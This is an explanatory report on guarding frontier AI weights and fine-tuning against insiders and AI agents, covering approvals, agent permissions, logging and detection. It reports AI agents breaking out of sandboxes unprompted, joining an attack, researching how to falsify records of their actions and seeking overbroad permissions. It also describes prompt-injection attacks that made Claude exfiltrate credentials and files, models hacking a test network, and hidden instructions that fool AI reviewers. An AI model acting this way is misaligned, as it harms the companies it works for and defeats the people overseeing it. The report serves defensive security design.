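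Temporary permissions further reduce the number of people with access at any given moment. Google keeps a list of employees eligible for a powerful role, but they have none of its powers until somebody approves a request. If 100 eligible people each held access for eight hours a week, about five of them would have it at a typical moment. An attacker who stole one of their passwords at random would usually not get the role's powers, and would have to wait or make a request that a second person would see.

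### The arithmetic of collusion

Suppose that each of n people is corrupt with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the group contains at least one corrupt person is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the probability that it contains at least two is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

Nobody knows the real value of p. The table uses 0.5%, which would mean about ten corrupt employees at a company of 2,000.

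| Size of group | At least one corrupt person | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.45% | 0.01% |

Limiting the size of the group with access and requiring a second person's approval work much better together than either does alone. A group of 100 is a serious risk if any member can act alone. Requiring a second person cuts that risk by about three-quarters. Reducing the group to 20 cuts it by another factor of 20, because the chance of a corrupt pair falls roughly with the square of the group's size.

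The table overstates the danger because two people who became corrupt independently probably wouldn't know about each other. One might be selling secrets while the other has a grudge, and either would take a big risk by asking a colleague to help. A requester who can choose their own approver needs to find an accomplice only once, so a company can make collusion harder by having software choose the approver at random. If a group of 100 contains one corrupt requester and one other corrupt person, a random choice from the other 99 picks the accomplice about 1% of the time.

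But people don't become corrupt independently, and this matters more. Someone who has decided to steal the weights may try to recruit a friend. If a lone corrupt member succeeds one time in five, the probability of a corrupt pair rises from 9% to 15% in the group of 100, and from 0.45% to 2.3% in the group of 20. An outside attacker can also recruit both people. RAND's experts estimated that a criminal group's bribes would succeed 60–80% of the time. At that rate, two independent attempts would both succeed 36–64% of the time. A second approver still helps against this attacker, but much less than the table suggests, and makes it more likely that someone reports the approach.

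Shared managers create a similar problem. If the requester and the approver both report to the same corrupt manager, the manager may be able to get access without accomplices by telling one employee to request it and the other to approve it.

Stolen credentials are probably the most common way for two approvals to come from one source. Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large company everyone tends to use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into several. They suggest that the requester also confirm risky actions on a specially secured phone. Phone confirmation doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who will just confirm, so they recommend also requiring a second person's approval.

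Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting two approvals at once through a shared weakness such as this. The risk in the group of 20 then rises from 0.45% to about 1.4%. Making the group smaller would hardly reduce it, so a company would gain more by giving its approvers different managers and devices.

Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded insiders who have access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the people who use the approval system. Anthropic said the system made it less likely that one compromised account would expose the weights. That is a good reason to have it, but it doesn't establish how well the system would stop two employees working together.

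### Nuclear weapons

The US military has long required two people to be present for many kinds of work on nuclear weapons. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), nobody may work alone in certain areas, called "no-lone zones". Both people must have passed a personnel reliability program, know the safety requirements of the task and be able to notice promptly when the other does something wrong. They must also act immediately to stop it.

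Some of the smaller rules are as useful as the main one. Two people with only interim certification may not pair up, and neither may a guard who controls entry to the zone and someone inside it. Units must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, even if that person did nothing. A later instruction, the US Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), replaced this text but still includes two-person requirements.

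In American missile silos, the equipment also enforces the two-person rule. A launch requires turning two keys within a short time of each other, and the keys are too far apart for one person to do this, according to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

There is no public record of anyone setting off an American nuclear weapon without authorization, though some of the credit belongs to locks, codes and guards rather than to approval rules. The record on carelessness is worse, and safeguards can fail this way even when nobody is corrupt. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody realized for about 36 hours. Many people had handled the missiles, and several had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads.

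An approver at an AI company usually has a harder job than a missile technician's partner, because the approver sees only a description of what a colleague plans to do. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to approve narrow, well-defined actions. An approver knows what will happen if the request is to "copy this checkpoint once to this data centre", but approving eight hours of administrator access means trusting the colleague for that whole period.

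### Large software companies

Google is the closest precedent for AI companies. Most of its staff cannot log in directly to the machines that run its services. They send commands through proxies, which are programs that carry out a limited set of operations and record each one. Commands that could delete data or shut down a service need a second person's approval, while harmless ones, such as listing how much computing a service uses, do not.

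Nobody may get access alone to the most critical services, such as those that manage identities, even in an emergency. People request this access so rarely that a security team checks every case afterwards. Google makes one exception, for when the approval system has locked everybody out. The keys for this are on offline, tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the complete session when someone uses them.

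Google's experience shows that a huge company can work under these rules every day. It is weaker evidence that the rules stop dishonest insiders, because Google doesn't report how many they have caught or deterred. The rules also don't protect material outside their scope, such as the documents Linwei Ding took, which he already had permission to read.

### How approval fails

An approver who handles 20 requests a day sees about 5,000 a year. None of them may well be malicious, which makes it hard to keep reading them carefully. Barrett and colleagues warn that even audits can become rubber stamps without a culture that values them. A company could measure the problem by submitting bad requests on purpose and counting how many are approved, much as security teams test employees with fake phishing emails.

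Approvers may also notice a problem and approve anyway because they don't feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards, or having an independent auditor check a share of all approvals. A later referral is fine for most software because engineers can undo a bad change, but it comes too late once a copy of the weights has left the company. People asked to approve copying therefore need a private way to object beforehand.

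Emergency overrides exist because an approval system can break, or can stop engineers from fixing something else that has broken. At Google, an engineer can use one to deploy unreviewed code. The engineer has to give a reason, and the system alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service. Overrides are dangerous if people get used to them. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to its controls and bypasses of them among its remaining work.

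The Air Force also permits exceptions in an emergency, but only if people's safety or the security of a weapon is under immediate threat, and exercises don't count. AI companies could be similarly strict. An outage might justify restarting a server without approval, but it would hardly ever justify starting a new fine-tuning run or copying the weights to a new location, so an emergency override could exclude those actions.

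The approval system's administrators can also be a weak point. An administrator who can add approvers can add an accomplice or a fake account to approve their own request. RAND counts such changes as sensitive interactions, so they need approval too. At Google, changing the policy for a service is a code change that needs review. A company could also borrow the Air Force's rule about guards and bar the approval system's administrators from acting as approvers.

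RAND wants an executive to approve every full copy of the weights, which should stop a group of engineers from quietly agreeing among themselves to make one. But executives are the hardest case, because their approval makes it harder for everyone else to refuse. The company should require other approvals as well, at least one of them from someone whose job doesn't depend on that executive. At SL4, RAND also gives the security team a veto over decisions that could weaken security, even decisions that matter to the business.

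These measures would not stop a chief executive who is prepared to replace the security team. But getting access would take longer and more people would know about it, which could help if they are willing to speak up.

### AI agents as approvers

AI models already help with some of this work. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially edits to less sensitive files and small updates to changes that are already approved. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes using GPT-4 to suggest which role an employee should request, while people check the request and give any further approval the role requires. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI predicts that models will soon drive most security work, including defence against other models.

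There is a good case for using AI models as reviewers. A model can read every line of a long change and the whole of a dataset, at any hour. Fear of annoying a manager is also less likely to influence a model than a junior engineer. A model may already be better than a busy colleague at noticing that a dataset doesn't match its description.

A second approver is meant to be someone who is unlikely to fail in the same way and at the same time as the first. Copies of a model can fail together, as OpenAI's agents did when they joined the attack on Hugging Face. If an agent requests access and a copy of the same model approves, the company learns very little. A different company's model would be better, but a dishonest employee could still hide instructions to it in the code or data it reviews. The employee could also test many versions of those instructions in private, which they can't do with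 a human colleague.

It seems reasonable to let AI reviewers block a request or send it to a person, but not to count them toward the two required human approvals. A mistaken approval could lead to the theft of the company's weights, which is much worse than the delay caused by a mistaken refusal. People may still review a request less carefully once a model has found nothing wrong with it. An AI approver would be fine for low-stakes actions, such as fine-tuning a small model whose weights are already public.

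Companies also need a rule for requests that come from agents. If a researcher starts an agent and then approves its request, only one person has taken part. The researcher should count as the requester, and somebody else should approve.

### What the delay costs

RAND warns that its security reviews may introduce a significant delay, but how much the delay matters depends heavily on the action. Companies rarely need to copy the full weights. If one did so every month and each request took an extra day, the delays would total 12 days a year, on work that it usually plans well in advance. Companies change the code that guards the weights more often, but few of those changes are urgent, so the protection seems clearly worth the delay in both cases.

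Controlling fine-tuning this way takes much more staff time. If 100 researchers each start five jobs a day and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing would take about 42 hours a day, which is full-time work for five people. Researchers would also lose time waiting. If AI agents started 10,000 jobs a day, the company would need over 100 full-time reviewers. It would probably have far fewer, and they would start approving jobs without reading the requests.

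Google says that human review before deployment doesn't suit the iterative way it develops machine-learning code, and that it uses other controls there instead.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI reduced standing privileges and isolated its research systems more strictly, with "great cost and delays to frontier research". Most of the cost and delay presumably came from rebuilding systems and pausing work until it met the new requirements, so we can infer little from them about the burden of requiring approvals. But OpenAI's response suggests that a leading company will accept serious delays after a bad enough incident.

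Approving projects instead of single jobs would take less time. Two people could agree that a team may fine-tune a particular checkpoint on certain datasets for two weeks, within a computing budget, and software would reject any job outside those terms. Researchers and their agents could then run hundreds of experiments without asking again. The approvers would have to read the datasets carefully at the start, and the team would need a new approval to add another. Reading datasets works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material, so the approvers would have to examine the tasks and the grader instead. For the strongest unreleased models, where one bad variant could do the most harm, it may still be worth having a person approve every run.

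## Limiting what AI agents are permitted to do

Software can hold an AI agent to the terms of an approved project only if it can tell the agent apart from the researcher who started it. It cannot tell them apart when the agent runs under the researcher's own account, because their requests look identical.

### Identity, credentials and permissions

Each agent should have its own identity, linked to the person it works for. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this because shared credentials make it unclear who is accountable. A separate identity also lets the company shut down one agent without locking out the researcher.

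An agent often proves its identity with a token that works for anyone who presents it. NIST warns that people leave such tokens unprotected in settings files and logs, which agents read as part of their work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. If each token covers one task and expires within hours, an agent that finds last month's token can't use it. Never giving the agent the credential is safer still. OpenAI lets the setup program for its cloud coding agents use secrets to install software, then removes the secrets before the agent starts work.

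An agent's permissions should be no wider than those of its task or of the person it acts for:

agent's permissions = person's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in both sets. If a researcher may use 40 checkpoints and the task needs one of them, the agent gets only that one. If the task needs a checkpoint the researcher may not use, the agent doesn't get it. Any helper agents it starts should have the same permissions or fewer.

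Someone other than the agent should decide which permissions a task needs. When Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data inside Anthropic, it chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An automated check blocked the change. But people can't always list the right permissions in advance. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set permissions when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. Permissions are easier to list for fine-tuning than for most work, because a fine-tuning job mainly needs a checkpoint, data, code and chips.

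Agents should also have no network access by default. OpenAI (2026) says its internal coding agents can reach expected sites, cannot reach certain others, and need approval for unfamiliar ones. One blocked site is Pastebin, where anyone can post text.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a shared commercial computer. The computer's compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave it the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no permission to change the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide permissions is led to use them for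 someone who lacks them.

A scheduler for training jobs can fail in the same way. It has to start jobs that read many checkpoints, so if it checks only its own permissions, anyone who can submit a job can fine-tune any of those models. The scheduler should check whether the person who made the original request may use the checkpoint, even if the request has passed through several agents.

An AI agent that obeys false instructions is a confused deputy too. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 security exercise in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but it also told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts.

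Another attack got past a list of permitted sites. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers because it can't work without them. An outsider reported that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter let the files through because they were going to a permitted address. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting requests that don't carry the session's own token.

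Checking the requester's permissions would have stopped Hardy's user but not these two attacks, because in both cases Claude was working for someone who had access. Limiting the agent's permissions to what its task required would have helped more. An agent testing a training method has no reason to read its user's cloud credentials, so it should not be able to.

Deciding whose permissions an agent should have is harder when it serves a whole team. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* describes an agent for workplace chat whose identity belongs to a channel, so anyone in the channel can use it by default. Administrators can limit its access to what the channel's least-privileged member may see. This prevents a junior employee from using the agent to read a manager's files, but it also prevents the manager from using the agent to read those files in that channel.

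### An agent that runs a fine-tuning experiment

Suppose again that a researcher asks an agent to test whether a new training method makes a model less likely to flatter its users. This time, two people have approved the project. Their approval covers one checkpoint, two datasets and a fixed computing budget for two weeks. The rest of the rules might look like this.

The agent gets its own identity and a token that expires after eight hours. It can read the project's code, the two datasets, the manual for the training software and the results of its own jobs. It can't read the researcher's email, other teams' files or any weights.

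To start a job, the agent fills in a template. It can choose the learning rate, the number of training steps up to a maximum, and an adapter rank of up to 16. It can pick only the checkpoint and datasets that the project covers. The scheduler checks the completed template against the project's terms and confirms that the researcher still has access to the checkpoint. It then runs the job under a separate identity, which can read that one checkpoint and write to one folder but has no network access.

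A fixed template is awkward for this experiment because a new training method needs new code, which an agent could also use to extract the weights. The agent could first develop its code on a small open model, where it can run any code because the weights are already public. Once the code works, a person reviews it and registers that exact version, and the template accepts only that version. The company should still limit the job's output in case the reviewer missed something.

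The scheduler saves the new checkpoint in a restricted folder, along with a record of the original checkpoint, the data, the code, the agent and the researcher. The agent can't open the checkpoint, but it can submit a second template that runs standard tests and returns the scores with, say, 200 sample answers. The system deletes the checkpoint after two weeks unless somebody gets permission to keep it.

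| Step | Who can authorize it |
|---|---|
| Change the learning rate or number of steps | The agent, within the template |
| Run standard tests on the new checkpoint | The agent, within the template |
| Use new training code or a new dataset | A person other than the researcher |
| Exceed the computing budget | A person other than the researcher |
| Keep the checkpoint for more than two weeks | A person other than the researcher |
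| Let other staff use the new model | Two people, after safety tests |
| Copy the full weights elsewhere | Several people, including an executive |

One reader of NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. This agent could still do harm within its limits. It might train for too long, which can make some models broadly misaligned, or report only the results that make the method look good. But the misaligned model would stay in a folder that the agent can't open, and nobody could deploy it without another approval. To catch misleading results, the researcher has to check the agent's work as they would a colleague's.

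### How carefully people check requests

Requiring human approval only helps if people read what they approve. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. An earlier figure was 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

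The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an employee guarding a company's weights. Still, if two people independently checked each request and each caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, together they would catch only about 25%.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single steps, which is another reason to have them approve whole projects instead. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though presumably many of those rejections are about software design rather than safety.

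Anthropic's alternative is "auto mode", in which another AI model checks each risky action. It blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that it missed 17% of 52 overeager actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that staff examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

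If the checker missed 11% of dangerous commands at random, an agent that tried three of them would get at least one through about 30% of the time. That miss rate is acceptable for an extra layer of protection, but too high for the only barrier between an agent and a frontier model's weights. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Current standards and practice

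NIST has not yet produced a standard for agents' permissions. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Candidates include SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth, a widely used system for issuing tokens that grant a program limited access. A traditional OAuth token might let an agent submit any training job, while a newer extension could limit the token to one checkpoint and one dataset.

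The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has released a summary of them and is taking further feedback, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The centre now writes "SI", for superintelligence, instead of "AI".) The final product will be a practical guide with example systems. The guide's proposed uses include software development but not model training, so AI companies would have to adapt it.

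OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they limit their own coding agents. At OpenAI, agents work inside a sandbox that restricts where they can write files and what they can reach on the network. Administrators set the main requirements, which ordinary users can't override. Agents can run common harmless commands, such as checking a server's status, without asking. Rules block dangerous commands or send them for approval.

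Anthropic gives some of its agents, such as one that sorts support tickets, a single-purpose account with no human identity attached, according to its *Zero risk isn't the job*. This suits an agent that does one narrow job, but a research agent whose work changes every week needs permissions that change with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI now let AI models approve many of their agents' requests. Auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic. OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual mode. Approval by a model is reasonable for ordinary coding, where a mistake is usually reversible and colleagues can review the result, but not for copying weights.

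### Whether an agent could break the limits

The main objection to these limits is that software enforces most of them, and a capable agent may be able to defeat that software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published strong evidence for this on December 1, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help.

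Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with an infrastructure fault cutting short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had built the network with standard defences and, unlike in earlier tests, had not planted a way in.

The models began on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. They had to take over the administrator account for the network's research section, with no guidance beyond that goal (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). They studied how the systems worked, tested hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

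This result is especially relevant to permissions because the simulated company used Active Directory, Microsoft software that many organizations use to control who can access what. An agent that takes over the Active Directory administrator account can grant itself almost any permission in that part of the network, so the limits on its original account no longer restrict it.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking. Automated defences were running, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems had only security updates from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The test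 may have been harder in other ways, because the models had no internet access and the small network had no real users or neglected old systems to exploit.

Some of these conditions are realistic for an AI company. An agent used there already has some internal access, so the router mistake arguably made the test more like an insider's attack. Companies also use some models internally without the public safeguards. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, because an alert security team might well notice 15 hours of probing.

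The test also measured what the models could do when told to attack, not whether they would attack unprompted. But OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes in July without being told to. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. The objection therefore seems right for any company whose agents run on the general research network, where only ordinary permission software keeps them from accessing the weights.

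### Enforcing limits from outside

A company can make the limits much harder to break by enforcing them on systems the agent can't reach. Anthropic does this on a small scale with Cowork, which runs Claude's code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within the user's real one. In the original design, two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms worked from outside the virtual machine, so they would have kept working even if Claude had gained full control inside it. Cowork also keeps the user's credentials outside the virtual machine.

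A company could keep its checkpoints and training machines on a separate network. Agents would have a single narrow connection to it, which accepted filled-in job templates and returned test results. The hardware limits that RAND proposes for SL4 could cap the data that leaves, no matter what software an agent took over. Approvals could require a person to touch a physical security key, which an agent can't do. The approver would also need to see the request on a separate, trusted screen, because otherwise an agent that controlled their computer could show them one request while submitting another.

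AISI's result is weak evidence of how well the Astra models would do against a connection this narrow, because the models attacked a whole network of Windows servers, with many services to probe. A program that only reads job templates could be small enough for people to check line by line.

Still, that program might contain a flaw. Anthropic found that widely used isolation software held up well in its products, while a network filter it had written itself failed. A company should therefore keep its custom code to a minimum. It also has to watch who writes that code, because agents now write so much of it, and an agent that can't get past the current controls might be able to weaken the next version. Anthropic lists a compromised agent that introduces a malicious change among the threats it designs its controls against.

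Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Companies that considered using Cowork complained that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. A company that isolates its training machines would need monitoring inside the isolated network as well as at its edge.

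### What the limits cost

Blocking everything by default means someone has to configure each exception, which is why Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance. This is a bigger problem for research than for routine software work, because researchers often try things that nobody has set up before.

Waiting for a human reviewer adds to the delay. If the agent in the fine-tuning example finishes its code at 7 p.m. and the reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., the experiment is delayed by at least 14 hours. The agent can keep testing on the open model, but it may not learn much about how the method works on the larger one.

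A firm boundary can also speed up work because an agent needs less supervision inside it. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission requests fell by 84%. Among business customers that have adopted auto mode, users ship about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose it may have been more productive anyway. These figures also measure coding, and more code changes do not necessarily mean faster research.

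Laboratories have so far balanced speed and safety partly according to how dangerous they think a model is. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls, including isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. The company paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

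Companies also face strong pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive for it. As agents become more useful, each restriction means giving up more productivity, and companies will be tempted to relax the ones that have never visibly prevented anything.

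Varying the limits by checkpoint would keep most of the benefit while delaying less work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed tiers of access to a company's most advanced internal models, based on what people need. Under a similar system, agents could work freely on open models, use templates for models the company already sells, and need a person's approval for every training run on the strongest unreleased models. Most experiments could begin on open models, and only the methods that worked there would have to wait for approval.

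## Logging access and detecting misuse

Permissions and approvals sometimes fail, and some misuse breaks no rule that software can enforce. A company then depends on its records to find out what happened, preferably in time to limit the damage.

### What a useful record contains

At SL1, RAND asks only for a log of which account opened the weights and when. That is too little to investigate an unapproved training run, because a researcher, the researcher's agents or someone with a stolen password might have used the account. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, a list of NIST controls from the US program that approves cloud services for government use, calls for each record to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of everyone and everything involved.

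Fine-tuning needs a few more details. For the earlier example of an agent that tests a new training method, the record of one job might look like this:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Who or what acted | Agent 4471, and the model it runs on |
| For whom | The researcher who started it |
| Under which approval | Project number and the two approvers |
| Checkpoint | Hashes of the original and the new one |
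| Code and data | Hashes of the exact versions used |
| Computing | 16 chips for 3 hours |
| What left the system | Test scores and 200 sample answers, with a stored copy |
| Outcome | Completed |

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, so investigators can tell exactly which version a job used, provided the company also keeps the file. They also need a copy of the data that left, because a 168 MB adapter and 168 MB of test results look the same in a record that lists only the amount of data.

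The scheduler and the output channel should write these records, not the agent, because many of OpenAI's agents researched how to falsify records of their actions. The log should also include refused requests, because an agent that requests six forbidden checkpoints before requesting a permitted one warrants review.

### Records that administrators cannot rewrite

Starting at SL2, RAND wants companies to record every sensitive interaction in a log that people can add to but not edit. Ordinary permissions can stop most staff from editing the log, but not an administrator who controls the permissions. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* warns that people with privileged access who are under audit may obstruct the audit or modify the records.

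Chained hashes make such changes detectable. With each record, the software stores a hash that covers both the record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ recordᵢ)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If somebody alters record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the later ones. An administrator could still recalculate every hash from record 500 onwards. To detect this, the company has to regularly send the latest hash to somebody the administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If it does so every hour, the administrator has at most an hour to rewrite a record undetected.

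Checking a long chain is slow. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving one record belongs to a chain of 80 million could take 800 MB of data. They reduce this to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree. Software hashes each record, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains at the top, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. Any change to a record changes the top hash. An auditor checking one record needs only the neighbouring hash at each level, or about 27 hashes for 80 million records.

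Crosby and Wallach's version also lets an auditor confirm that today's log still contains all of yesterday's. This would expose an administrator who restored an old copy of the log and continued from there. Their prototype added 1,750 records a second on one processor core, so logging a million interactions would take about ten minutes, which is too little computing time to justify going without this protection.

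These methods detect tampering only if somebody checks, and they cannot stop an administrator from destroying the log. RAND therefore calls for hardware to protect the log at SL4. A data diode, a connection that physically carries data in only one direction, can send each record to a separate network that nobody on the sending side can reach. NIST's controls also include write-once storage and a rule that two people must approve deletions, but no FedRAMP baseline, even the strictest, requires either.

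Protecting a log does not help with events it never recorded. An attacker might switch off logging or replace the logging software with a version that skips certain accounts. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes frequent comparisons between the security software in use and a protected master copy, which should reveal a replacement. NIST's controls call for an alert when logging fails, and an optional control shuts the system down. A shutdown seems right for machines that hold frontier weights, though it would be too drastic for most office software.

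### Matching jobs and checkpoints to approvals

The most useful check against unapproved fine-tuning compares both the machines' computing time and their stored files with what the company approved.

To track computing time, the scheduler gives every approved job a number. Software on each machine reports which programs used its chips and for how long. Another program looks for chip use without a valid job number and for jobs that ran much longer than approved.

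The company keeps a registry of every stored checkpoint and adapter, recording its hash, the job that made it and its parent checkpoint (or checkpoints, for a merged model). A scanner searches the company's storage for files that could contain weights, calculates their hashes and looks them up in the registry. Any file without an entry needs an explanation. RAND already expects companies at SL2 to search their networks for untracked copies of weights, and this extends that search to altered versions.

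A registry of parents also helps in an emergency, because a company that discovers a dangerous checkpoint can immediately list every model derived from it. Such a list might have helped OpenAI in July, when staff at first missed a running checkpoint related to its dangerous research model.

A similar idea appears in proposals for international treaties. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities. Inspectors verify the registry, perhaps by re-running some of the declared work, and then check that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

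A company has an easier task than treaty inspectors in one respect, because it owns the chips and can read all the code. But treaties target enormous training runs, and fine-tuning can be tiny. Suppose an insider trains an adapter for a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, going through them ten times. At about four operations per parameter per token, this takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about six minutes. (In practice several chips would share the work, because the model doesn't fit on one.)

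A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours a month. If crashes and restarts left just 0.1% of that time unexplained, it would be enough to train more than 70,000 of these adapters. Comparing monthly totals would therefore miss small fine-tuning jobs. To detect them, the company has to match every program that runs on every chip, however briefly, to a job.

### What the matching would miss

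An insider could hide unauthorized training inside an approved job by swapping the dataset or adding a few minutes of extra training at the end. The scheduler can make this harder by calculating the hashes of the code and data instead of trusting what the user typed. A match shows only that somebody registered the job, and the resulting model could still be unsafe if the approvers failed to notice that the data were harmful.

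A scanner that looks for very large files would find a full checkpoint but miss an adapter, especially if the insider encrypted it or gave it a misleading name. The 26-byte adapter described earlier would fit in a file name. An insider could also keep an altered model in a machine's memory and use it for an afternoon without ever saving it.

Checking which weights a running model uses could close part of this gap. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights, and it works on the systems that serve customers. In principle, the prototype should detect an adapter loaded after safety testing. While developing it, Anthropic began adding cryptographic signatures to all its internal token traffic, and this revealed one rare, harmless fault.

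The records themselves may be incomplete or false. Many companies will have old checkpoints that nobody documented. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that AI models can help reconstruct missing history but may invent it, so a company would do better to delete or lock away old checkpoints it can't explain. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, cites research showing that people can forge training logs that pass a partial re-run, with fewer resources than honest training takes. *SciCheck* has scientists commit to a hash of their checkpoints before they learn which parts will be checked.

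Forgery is harder when the scheduler writes the records, but a company could still re-run a sample of jobs to check whether the stated data and code produce the stated checkpoint. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes such checks for large training runs. It expects their costs to grow in proportion to the computing used, and notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than 20%. Re-running one job in 100 would add roughly 1% to the computing used, but would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one of ten forged jobs.

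Finally, matching doesn't help once somebody has copied a model out, because any later training happens on other people's chips. It also won't catch a person who misuses an approved helpful-only model without changing it.

### Why most alarms are false

To find misuse that breaks no simple rule, a company has to look for unusual behaviour. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes automated detection of things like sudden increases in data flow, long connections and large outputs that aren't readable text. Because misuse is rare, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms.

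Suppose a company records a million sensitive interactions a month, of which five are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious interactions and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. The probability that an alarm is real is

(5 × 0.9) ÷ (5 × 0.9 + 999,995 × 0.001) ≈ 0.45%

The detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a month and four or five true ones, so only about one alarm in 220 is real.

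If each alarm takes 20 minutes to check, 1,000 alarms take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. A frontier company can easily afford that, but keeping two people alert through hundreds of false alarms in a row is much harder. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* cites studies of people who monitor power stations, factories and ships, which suggest that most operators would lose faith in an alarm system well before half its alarms were false. To keep false alarms to even half of the total, the detector in this example could wrongly flag only about one honest interaction in 220,000.

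Grouping alarms by person or agent can help a great deal. Suppose 2,000 people and agents each account for 500 of the million interactions, and one of them is responsible for all five malicious interactions. The company now investigates only when one person or agent has caused several alarms in a month.

| Alarms needed | Honest people and agents flagged | Chance of flagging the culprit |
|---|---|---|
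| 1 | 787 | over 99% |
| 2 | 180 | over 99% |
| 3 | 29 | 99% |
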